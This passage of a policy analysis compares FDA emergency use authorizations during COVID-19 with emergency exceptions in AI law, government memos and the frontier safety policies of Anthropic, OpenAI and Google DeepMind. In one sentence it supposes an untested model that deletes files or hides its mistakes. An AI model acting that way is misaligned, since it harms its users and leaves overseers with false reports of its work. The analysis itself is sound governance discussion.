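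But the model may change before those tests finish. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and had a successor by August, so a two-month follow-up would have taken up much of the time between versions. In its vaccine guidance, the FDA asked manufacturers that changed their production process to show that the new batches were comparable with the old ones. A developer could similarly name the version that an exception covers and repeat a fixed set of tests after each update. These tests might still miss a new fault, because a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways they do not measure.

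Two months may also be the wrong period for AI. Krause and Gruber could draw on long experience of when harmful effects appear after vaccination. No similar record exists for AI models, and a serious defect might appear only when someone gives the model a new tool or finds a new way to misuse it. Instead of copying the two-month figure, a developer could apply the same reasoning by asking how soon each kind of harm would become visible and watching for at least that long.

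#### Measuring the benefit

The FDA could set a 50% target because vaccine trials have an easily understood measure, the number of people who become ill with and without the vaccine. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. A coding benchmark score, for example, is little evidence of whether a model will help contain a cyberattack.

The problem is easier to manage when the model has a narrow use. Before an incident, a security team could prepare old attack logs in which it already knows every stolen credential, then count how many the new model, the fallback and human analysts each find in a fixed time. It could set the passing score before seeing the results, as the FDA did for vaccines. No single score would be enough for a general release with thousands of different uses, and a developer would struggle to show that the benefits outweigh the risks even if it knew the risks well.

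## What emergency authorizations got right and wrong

The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test of the emergency procedure so far. Five American cases are useful to compare: two treatments, two kinds of diagnostic test, and the vaccines. In most of them, the FDA had to decide whether to let people use a product on less evidence than it normally wants. With the first virus test, much of the harm came from keeping unreviewed products out of use.

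### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorized two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. Laboratory studies had suggested the drugs could stop the virus at doses people tolerate. A brief report on 100 Chinese patients described faster improvement, and a French survey of 20 patients found that hydroxychloroquine reduced the amount of virus. Neither was a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so other differences between patients could have explained the results.

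RECOVERY, a British trial run by Oxford University, tested several treatments at once, including hydroxychloroquine. By early June, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients given the drug had died, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 on usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result made a worthwhile benefit unlikely. The investigators announced it on 5 June, and the FDA revoked its emergency authorization of the drug ten days later, 79 days after issuing it.

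In its revocation memo, the FDA (2020) said that its pharmacologists had also re-examined the laboratory studies. The original argument relied on high concentrations of the drug in the lungs, but the studies had measured the drug in the fluid around cells. On a like-for-like comparison, the authorized dose would leave too little free drug in the lungs to affect the virus, and a dose high enough to work would be toxic. Part of the mistake was therefore in how the agency read evidence it already had in March, and a more sceptical first review might have caught it without a new trial.

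The monitoring produced very little useful evidence. By 22 May the federal stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, and the fact sheets made doctors responsible for reporting their patients' outcomes. By 26 May the government had reports on 1,763 people. Nobody knew how many of the courses had reached patients, so the reporting rate is unknown. Almost 32% of the patients in the reports had died, but without an untreated group for comparison, nobody could tell from this figure whether the drug had helped or harmed them. An AI developer that hosts its model would have far more complete records, but it would still need something to compare them with.

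### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it carries their antibodies. The Mayo Clinic began supplying it in April 2020 under an expanded access programme. By the time the FDA authorized plasma for hospital patients on 23 August, more than 70,000 people had received it through the programme, which had no untreated comparison group.

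The FDA's *Clinical Memorandum* (2020) describes how the agency tried to work around this gap. Nobody had to measure antibody levels before a transfusion, so some patients happened to get strong plasma and others weak. Across all patients, seven-day survival was the same in both groups. Among those not on a ventilator, 11% died after strong plasma and 14% after weak plasma. The difference was larger, 6.3% against 11.3%, in a subgroup the analysts picked after the fact: patients under 80, not on a ventilator, and treated within three days of diagnosis. Two small randomized trials, both stopped early, had found no significant benefit.

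The FDA reviewer concluded that plasma "may be effective" but that randomized trials were still needed. A panel at the US National Institutes of Health also reviewed the FDA's analyses and noted in *The COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel's Statement on the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) that no adequately powered, well-controlled randomized trial had shown plasma to be effective and safe.

The memo also shows a weakness in the legal test for alternatives. By August, a trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. Remdesivir shortened recovery and had its own EUA. Because the FDA had approved neither drug for COVID-19, it could find that plasma had no "adequate, approved, and available" alternative. This mattered little for plasma, because doctors could give it alongside either drug. It would matter more for an AI model that replaces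 its fallback, since a strict reading of "approved" could keep a better-tested model from counting as an alternative.

RECOVERY then tested plasma on a much larger scale. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports that, among 11,558 patients, 24% died within 28 days both with and without plasma. *Convalescent Plasma Treatment in Patients with Covid-19* (Jorda, Kussmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 16 randomized trials, including RECOVERY, and found death rates of 23.8% with plasma and 24.4% without.

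Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023), in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*, dispute what these results mean. They argue that RECOVERY enrolled people up to 14 days into their illness, while donated antibodies help mainly in the first days, before the body makes its own. A trial of 160 older people with mild symptoms supports their argument. Of those who received strong plasma within three days of falling ill, 16% developed severe breathing problems, compared with 31% on placebo. But the original authorization covered only hospital patients, who tend to be further into the illness, so the argument supports giving plasma early more than it supports the FDA's decision.

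The FDA corrected this decision slowly. In early 2021, Villa's FDA review, *Clinical Memorandum*, recommended dropping weak plasma and giving strong plasma early. The agency limited plasma to patients with weakened immune systems in December 2021, 16 months after the first authorization, and licensed it for the same group in December 2024. An FDA (2025) memo recommended ending the EUA because the licensed product could meet the remaining need.

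### Two kinds of test, two opposite mistakes

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, began developing a test for the virus in mid-January 2020. The FDA authorized it on 4 February, and the CDC sent kits to public laboratories. Within days, many of those laboratories reported that the kits did not work properly. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, attributes the failure to poor internal controls. *CDC Knowingly Shipped Flawed COVID-19 Test Kits to Public Labs*, from the trade publication G2 Intelligence, summarizes a more damaging claim by National Public Radio that a final check had shown a 33% failure rate and the CDC shipped the kits anyway.

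Hospital and university laboratories could have filled part of the gap. They ordinarily used their own tests without FDA review, but once the government had declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to obtain an EUA first. This requirement made alternatives harder to use just as the authorized test was failing. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start using tests they had validated, provided they applied for an EUA within 15 business days.

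For 25 days, the United States relied mainly on one faulty test while the virus spread. Nobody can say how many infections an earlier policy change would have prevented, because laboratories also lacked supplies and staff. Still, the FDA had compared unreviewed tests with reviewed ones, when the real alternative for many patients was no test. Someone who refuses to allow an AI model because its evaluation is unfinished could make the same error if the approved model has stopped working.

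The FDA was then too lenient with antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection. Under a policy of 16 March, companies could sell these tests after doing their own checks and notifying the agency. They had to state that the FDA had not reviewed the test, but they did not have to apply for an EUA later. Many tests reached the market, and some were inaccurate and some were falsely marketed as FDA-approved. On 4 May the FDA set minimum levels of accuracy and began requiring commercial makers to submit their data within ten business days. Two senior FDA officials later acknowledged that the March policy had been flawed.

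The February relaxation covered specialist laboratories and set a deadline for outside review. The March policy looked similar but left the judgement to companies that stood to profit from sales.

The new minimum standard required antibody tests to detect 90% of past infections and to clear 95% of people who had never been infected. Suppose 5% of a population has had the virus. Out of 1,000 people, a test that just met this standard would correctly identify 45 of the 50 with a past infection, but it would also wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the positive results would be false. A less accurate test could easily persuade people that they had some immunity when they had none.

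### The vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines had by far the strongest evidence when the FDA authorized them. The trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine enrolled about 44,000 people, and Moderna's about 30,000. Each vaccine cut COVID-19 cases by about 95%, compared with the 50% the FDA had asked for in its guidance. The FDA authorized both in December 2020. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine followed on 27 February 2021, after a trial of about 44,000 people in which it prevented about two-thirds of moderate and severe cases.

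On 13 April the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Doctors had reported six cases of a rare and dangerous clotting disorder among about 6.8 million doses, or roughly one per 1.1 million. At that rate, the trial, in which about 22,000 people received the vaccine, had only about a 2% chance of including a case. By the rule of three, researchers would have needed to vaccinate about 3.4 million people to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Finishing the trial on the normal schedule would not have made it large enough to detect the disorder reliably.

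The warning system worked partly because the disorder was unusual. It combined blood clots with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, so a handful of reports stood out. The heart problems linked to hydroxychloroquine were harder to interpret, because COVID-19 was making the same patients gravely ill. Similarly, people monitoring an AI model would probably notice a bizarre failure quickly, but they could miss a modest rise in ordinary mistakes for months.

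The pause lasted ten days. The agencies looked for more cases, judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and allowed vaccination to resume with an added warning. Americans could get either of the other two vaccines in the meantime, which made it much easier to act on only six reports. A regulator with a single vaccine would have had to consider the infections that a pause would cause.

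### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

| Product | Evidence at the decision | What exposed the problem | Time until the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Laboratory work and small studies | A randomized trial | 79 days until the FDA revoked it |
| Plasma | Patient records with no untreated group, two small trials | Larger randomized trials | 16 months until the FDA limited it to patients with weak immunity |
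| CDC virus test | The CDC's own data | Complaints from laboratories | 25 days until other laboratories could start |
| Antibody tests | The makers' own checks | Poor results and false claims after sale | 7 weeks until the FDA required data |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | A large randomized trial | Reports of side effects | 45 days until the pause |

For the treatments, having a randomized trial already under way mattered most. The FDA could quickly revoke hydroxychloroquine's authorization because the RECOVERY trial was recruiting patients in Britain while American doctors were prescribing the drug. The 2.4 million courses in the United States produced almost no usable evidence. This suggests that a developer should not count on learning from emergency use, and should have a separate test running that could show that the model does more harm than good.

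Regulators did not always act quickly on trial results, though. RECOVERY stopped recruiting patients for plasma in January 2021, but the FDA took 11 months to limit it to patients with weakened immunity. Plasma was fairly safe and plausibly helped some patients, so the agency had reason to narrow its use in steps. An AI model with a few enthusiastic users and no obvious disasters might be just as hard to withdraw.

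Publishing a minimum standard beforehand seems to have helped as well. The vaccine makers knew what they had to show. For hydroxychloroquine and plasma, the FDA had only the loose "may be effective" criterion, which analysts could satisfy with a favourable subgroup. The FDA set no firm minimum for the antibody tests until May.

#### Political pressure

President Trump repeatedly promoted hydroxychloroquine, and The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020), a reprinted American news report, says critics harshly accused the FDA of putting politics ahead of science. One critic, Rick Bright, had led BARDA, the government agency that requested the authorization. According to Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020), Bright complained that some of the imported pills came from factories the FDA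 had not inspected. The FDA replied that it had tested the pills. By then, the government had moved Bright to another agency, and he was seeking reinstatement.

The pressure was more public for plasma. The Hospitalist's *Convalescent plasma actions spark trial recruitment* reports that the White House announced the authorization a day after Trump accused the FDA of delaying treatments to hurt his chances of re-election. The FDA's own press release called it "Another Achievement in Administration's Fight Against Pandemic". At the announcement, FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn said plasma would save 35 of every 100 patients. In the memo's data, patients given strong plasma had 3 to 5 fewer deaths per 100 than those given weak plasma. Hahn had presented a relative reduction as an absolute one, and within two days he admitted that the criticism was "entirely justified", according to POZ's *FDA Issues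 Emergency Use Authorization for COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*.

The separation of roles was weaker in practice than it looks in the statute. Both requests came from offices in the same government department as the FDA, and FDA scientists had helped produce the plasma analysis that their colleague reviewed. None of this proves that pressure changed either decision. The plasma reviewer detailed the weaknesses of the evidence, and a cautious official could have reached the same conclusion under such a low standard.

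The FDA faced political pressure over the vaccines too, including the reported White House attempt to block stricter guidance, but the vaccines still met a high standard. So pressure does not always produce a bad authorization, and the public guidance probably helped the FDA resist it.

#### Limits of the comparison

Five cases are too few to show how much each of at least four possible explanations mattered. The vaccines had a published standard, large trials and good surveillance, but they also happened to work extremely well. If they had failed, the same procedure would have led to a refusal and would be less well known. Hydroxychloroquine had a poor review, but it also did not work. These cases are among the best known, and all come from one regulator in one pandemic. The many authorizations that attracted little attention might suggest different lessons.

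A bad result does not prove that the decision was wrong at the time. In March 2020 doctors had no proven treatment, and hydroxychloroquine had decades of safety data. Someone using the expected-value rule might have allowed it for hospital patients even with a low chance of success. The weaker points were the misread laboratory studies and the lack of a working system for collecting results. The government could have fixed both without delaying the authorization.

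### Whether emergency use makes trials harder to finish

According to the WHO framework, wide use of an unproven drug can make it harder to recruit for trials, and at least one plasma trial seems to have stopped for this reason. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Convalescent Plasma Versus Standard Plasma* (2021) describes a New York study that ended enrolment after the FDA authorized plasma. The study had enrolled 74 patients, with only 15 in the comparison group, too few to learn much about survival.

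That was an exception among the trials that Jorda and colleagues reviewed. Seven others also stopped early, because plasma showed no sign of working or because they could not find enough patients. Some of the recruitment problems were unrelated to American policy. Trials in China and Spain, for example, ran short of patients when local infections fell. An American trial called C3PO had recruited 511 of a planned 900 people when it stopped in early 2021, according to Healio's *Another COVID-19 convalescent plasma trial ends prematurely* (2021). It stopped because plasma was not helping. But C3PO treated people who had not been admitted to hospital, whom the authorization did not cover, so its recruitment provides little evidence about the effect of emergency access.

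Paneth and colleagues argue that authorization encourages research. They count two randomized plasma trials before the EUA and 18 between then and September 2021. But trials take months, so more of them would have produced results in the later period anyway. RECOVERY began recruiting for plasma in May 2020, three months before the FDA acted. *Assessment of the Temporal Trajectory of Clinical Trials for COVID-19 Interventions* found that researchers registered 0.3 hydroxychloroquine trials a day before that drug's authorization and 1.7 a day in the following three months, but the drug was also getting enormous publicity at the time.

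The number of trials is also a poor measure of how much they can prove. *Association between convalescent plasma treatment and mortality in COVID-19* covers 33 randomized trials with 16,477 patients. RECOVERY accounts for 11,558 of those patients, and the other 32 trials average about 150 each.

The Mayo Clinic programme provides the best evidence of a missed opportunity. *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organizers planned for 5,000 patients and enrolled 105,717, about nine times as many as RECOVERY's plasma trial. Of the 2,239 participating sites, 378 started a randomized trial of some COVID-19 treatment before the authorization, but only 78 started one of plasma. Many of the remaining sites were not equipped for research, and their patients would probably never have been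 in a trial. Gustafson and colleagues could not tell how many patients the better-equipped sites treated. Even so, if one patient in ten had joined a randomized trial, the United States could have had an answer about plasma nearly as strong as Britain's.

The vaccine trials had trouble keeping their comparison groups, as the FDA had feared. *Long-Term Safety and Immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19)* reports that researchers in AstraZeneca's trial told 90.8% of the 32,450 participants which injection they had received, because other vaccines had become available to them. Moderna offered its vaccine to its placebo group soon after authorization. *Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover in COVID-19 Vaccine Efficacy* shows that researchers can still estimate long-term protection after such a switch, but less reliably than if the placebo group had stayed unvaccinated.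 Moderna and Pfizer already had their main results by then, so they lost information only about later years.

Uplift trials are the AI safety tests most exposed to this problem, because they need a group of people who work without the model. After a public release, those people could use the model anyway or could already have learned from it, and the trial would then understate how much the model helps. A developer that has to release early could protect this part of the evaluation by running the no-model group first.

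## Emergency exceptions in AI law, government rules and company policies

AI's emergency exceptions are scattered across laws, government memos and company policies, whereas American medicine has a single written procedure for emergencies. The exceptions in government rules mostly cover urgent needs, such as a threat to life or a military operation, while those in company policies mostly cover cases where a rival has released a dangerous model. A developer that wants to use a partly tested model to help in an emergency will therefore find little in its own policy that applies.

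None of the clauses below expressly requires that no alternative be available, which is one of the four criteria in the medical procedure. There are few public accounts of anyone using these clauses, so the evidence here is mostly about what they allow, not how well they work.

### The EU exception for high-risk systems

Article 46 of the EU AI Act is the closest AI equivalent to an emergency use authorization. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that ranks emergency calls or sorts patients by urgency, a provider must normally complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority (the body that polices products on sale) may allow a specific system to be used before the assessment is finished.

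The authority can grant an authorization only in response to a justified request and for exceptional reasons. The accepted grounds are public security and the protection of people's life and health, the environment, and key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorization covers one country for a limited period, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay. The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the authorization unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

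In an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system before getting authorization, as long as they request it during or after the use "without undue delay". If authorization is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. Article 46 sets no fixed deadline for the request, although the Act gives police at most 24 hours to request approval after urgent use of live facial recognition.

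The authority may excuse an unfinished procedure only after concluding that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A provider whose evaluation stopped early would have to persuade the authority of this without the tests that were supposed to show it. That requirement is stricter than "may be effective" and could defeat many requests in an emergency.

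Article 46 applies to a high-risk system built with a general-purpose model, but not to the model itself. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the exceptions in their own laws, and the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers negotiated a postponement to 2 December 2027 for most standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Nobody needs an exception from a duty before it applies, so a record of decisions under Article 46 is unlikely to build up soon.

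### Rules without an emergency exception

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a separate EU code of practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs it must judge a model's most serious risks acceptable before release, even in an emergency. However, a developer acting in good faith may send its full safety report to the EU's AI Office up to 15 business days late if it files an interim report by the release date. This would help a developer that had finished its tests but not written them up.

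California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no emergency exception either, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in design. Neither law lists tests that every model must pass before release, so developers have less need for an exception. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model.

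A developer that promised expert red-teaming in its framework could therefore break the law by skipping it. But the developer may change the framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. In an emergency, it could apparently change the framework, release the model and then publish the change within those 30 days, as long as it made no misleading statements about the risk.

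The framework that counts under these laws may not be the company's best-known policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law and the EU code. According to that document, the company's older Preparedness Framework can go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. An exception in either company's voluntary policy would not excuse a breach of its compliance framework.

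The June 2026 executive order on early government access sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Formally, a developer with an urgent reason could release sooner without an exception. The administration has not published the detailed framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a faster route for emergencies. Developers might still hesitate to treat the scheme as voluntary, because the government used export controls that same month to force Anthropic's newest models out of service.

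### Waivers for federal agencies

Federal agencies that use AI have a clearer way to get an exception than the developers that make it. Memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. High-impact AI includes systems that are a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

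An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a particular system, but must explain in writing why following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The first reason is the same comparison as in the worked example, where doing without the model can be more harmful than using it. The second is looser, because an agency could call many inconvenient delays unacceptable.

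The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recheck it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. A waiver has no fixed end date, so it can continue as long as the officer keeps certifying it. The memo also exempts small, time-limited pilots from the minimum practices if the officer certifies and tracks them. The memo does not cover systems used for national security.

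### Military waivers and the Pentagon's preference for speed

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023 and still in force in early 2026, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most new types before development and again before use in the field. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive their review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the legal review.

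The waiver lifts the review but not the directive's separate requirement for realistic testing. But senior officials use the review before fielding to check that the testing was good enough, and without it, the people who want the weapon are largely left to judge the tests themselves. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Congress has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, so it should learn of some waivers.

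A separate American law covers weapons that are used before testing ends. If the Pentagon fields a major weapon before the usual decision on full production, its director of operational testing must report on the tests so far to the defence secretary and the congressional defence committees as soon as practicable. The law doesn't prevent early use, but it ensures that someone outside the programme describes what the tests have and have not shown. No AI company policy has a direct equivalent to this requirement.

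In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what their users intend. The strategy calls for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

There is a serious argument for this strategy, because slow procurement can lead to soldiers' deaths and an enemy may not wait for the tests. For some uses, such as drafting routine documents, an error does little harm and speed probably matters more than further testing. But the strategy gives speed the same priority in uses with very different stakes. A serious defect would do far more harm in a model that helps choose targets than in one that drafts memos, so the expected-value rule could favour speed for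 memos and more testing for targeting. An exception also normally needs a named emergency and some way of ending. A standing preference for speed has neither, so officials have less reason to ask whether a particular delay would be harmful.

### Anthropic's emergency clause and what replaced it

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, probably came closest of any company's policy to having a true emergency clause. Anthropic promised to pause development or deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the exception to this promise for an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it. In that case, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if AI would help in the defence.

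The company said it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with British government guidance, noted that the policy mentioned communicating with governments only in this situation.

The clause named a harm and required that it be imminent and that the model be useful against it. These conditions are sensible, but the threshold was too high for a hacked company or an overwhelmed hospital ever to meet.

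In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the clause with a broader one that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an approaching catastrophe. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would also press the US government to regulate the risk. The main text remained firm, and in May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

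Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause, which also removed much of the need for an exception. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund write that the old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic might lower if rivals did not match them, while the new one begins with weaker commitments that Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards.

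#### Who approves a decision based on marginal risk

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, contains detailed rules on marginal risk. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that Anthropic's systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic makes this argument in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months.

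If Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must cover four extra subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals;
- how much that comparison affected the decision;
- the benefits of continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve it too. Unlike the 2023 clause, this gives people outside management a veto. But someone inside the company first has to decide that the role was "major" rather than partial.

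An emergency release also may not coincide with a Risk Report, because Anthropic does not publish one with every release. When it releases a model much more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a shorter analysis, but it does not state that the board and trust must approve this document.

A less noticed passage in Anthropic's policy may matter more to a developer short of time. Anthropic commits to either maintain the safeguards described in its latest Risk Report or record and report any noteworthy departure, usually in the next report. It should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this requirement does not cover temporary changes. In an emergency, Anthropic could apparently relax a safeguard for a few weeks and disclose it months later. The policy does not specify how long a temporary change can last.

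Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It has made no matching promise for when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company would feel the most pressure to release early. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, and an April revision made explicit that it is free to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

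### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI has a narrower clause in its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. Under the framework, a model with "High" ability in an area such as biology or hacking needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development as well. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes the four conditions. The company must:

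- rigorously confirm that the risk has really changed;
- tell the public that it is changing its requirements;
- conclude that the change would add little to the total danger of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Under the full framework, OpenAI will also share information to support its claim to be more protective. These conditions would rule out a quiet response to a rumour about a rival. But it is easy to be more protective than a company with almost no safeguards, so most of the protection comes from the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. The clause sets no end date and does not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves.

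OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board may review that decision, and the board may reverse it. The framework also lets the group fast-track urgent cases. This fast track is meant for responding to newly discovered dangers and has no provision for speeding up a release because customers need the model.

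The clause applies to safeguards, not tests. Every model the framework covers must complete a set of automated evaluations before deployment. The advisory group may request slower work, including expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, if it wants more evidence. If the automated scores stay below preset levels, the group may recommend taking no further action. A developer following this framework could therefore release a model without most of the slow tests and without needing an exception. However, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, which should make the group more cautious about a low score.

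#### The rewrite announced in August 2026

As written, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped many Astra workloads until they met tougher security rules. Some Astra training and testing continued under those rules.

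This was a substantial slowdown but not a halt. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the rule required a halt only until it had specified the safeguards, which it was doing. Even without an emergency clause, a rule can be interpreted in many ways if it depends on a standard the company has not yet written.

OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting a document that mostly dates from 2023. On 1 September OpenAI still used the existing framework to confirm Astra's Critical rating. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework that would require structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continued. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement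 by late November, so the four conditions from 2025 are the latest known terms.

### Google DeepMind

It is less clear what Google DeepMind would do. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In a September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) said its risk assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Neither change is an emergency clause. A company that decides case by case whether a risk is acceptable may feel less need for one, because it can weigh urgency in that decision. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell that the company had made an exception.

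### What marginal risk can and cannot justify

A developer can fairly lower its estimate of a release's harm when a rival's model is already public, but this marginal-risk argument is flawed when several developers use it at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each sell a model that an attacker could misuse to cause a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% if at least one of the models is available and close to zero if none is. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no marginal risk, because withdrawing it would leave the chance at 2% as long as the others stayed on sale. Anthropic gives this collective action problem as its reason for changing its policy. It promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal risk is small, but this disclosure informs the public without reducing the risk.

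The argument is especially weak after a cut-short evaluation, because the developer has to know how its own model compares with the rival's. Suppose the new model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks in hurried tests, while the rival's model scored 65% in careful tests by outsiders. The developer concludes that it is adding nothing new. But its model might have reached 75% with proper elicitation, and the developer has not run the tests that would have shown whether the marginal risk was small.

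The availability of a rival's model also does not reduce harm from the new model's own behaviour. If an untested model tends to delete files or hide its mistakes, its customers are harmed regardless of what other models are on the market. A developer can therefore cite marginal risk to excuse some missing misuse tests, but very few missing alignment tests.

### Whether written exceptions invite use

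The main argument for writing an exception down is that people will make exceptions anyway. Williams and Freund think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A written clause at least gives outsiders something to check the decision against, and it can require an explanation or an additional signature when people are in a hurry.

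Rigid rules can also distort the evidence. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Deadlines can similarly weaken testing. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and keeping strictly to the deadline would have made the tests worse. It disclosed the breach and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

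The opposing argument is that a promise is valuable because breaking it has consequences. Williams and Freund point out that releasing a model in breach of the pause commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and that a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A company that reports an unacceptable risk but defends the release anyway is unlikely to get the same reaction. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. An escape clause also gives a company that wants to use it a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small.

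Anthropic's record suggests another danger, that exceptions widen even when nobody uses them. In less than three years, its policy went from an exception for an imminent global catastrophe, to one for a rival with weaker safeguards, to no longer promising a pause. Yet in July 2026 the company wrote that the situation it was preparing for, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. Anthropic published its reasons for each change. Still, an emergency clause does not prevent whoever controls it from widening it later, though a statute like Article 46 is much harder to widen than a company policy.

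A company that wants credit for a firm rule should also state the exception next to the rule. Anthropic put its exception in a footnote, and many readers took the pause commitment to be unconditional. Some of them felt misled in 2026 when the company emphasized how conditional the commitment had been.

On balance, written exceptions are easier to justify when the grounds are narrow and someone other than the beneficiary decides. Article 46 comes closest to meeting both conditions, although its compliance requirement may be too strict for a real emergency. The company clauses are much easier to satisfy, and they address competition rather than need.

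### The rules compared

| Rule | Who may invoke it | Grounds | How long | What must still be done | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | A national authority; police and civil protection may start first | Public security, life and health, the environment, key assets | A limited period | Meet the Act's requirements and finish the assessment | The Commission and member states |
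| EU code of practice | The developer, for a late report only | Good faith | Up to 15 business days | Judge the risk acceptable and file an interim report | The EU's AI Office |
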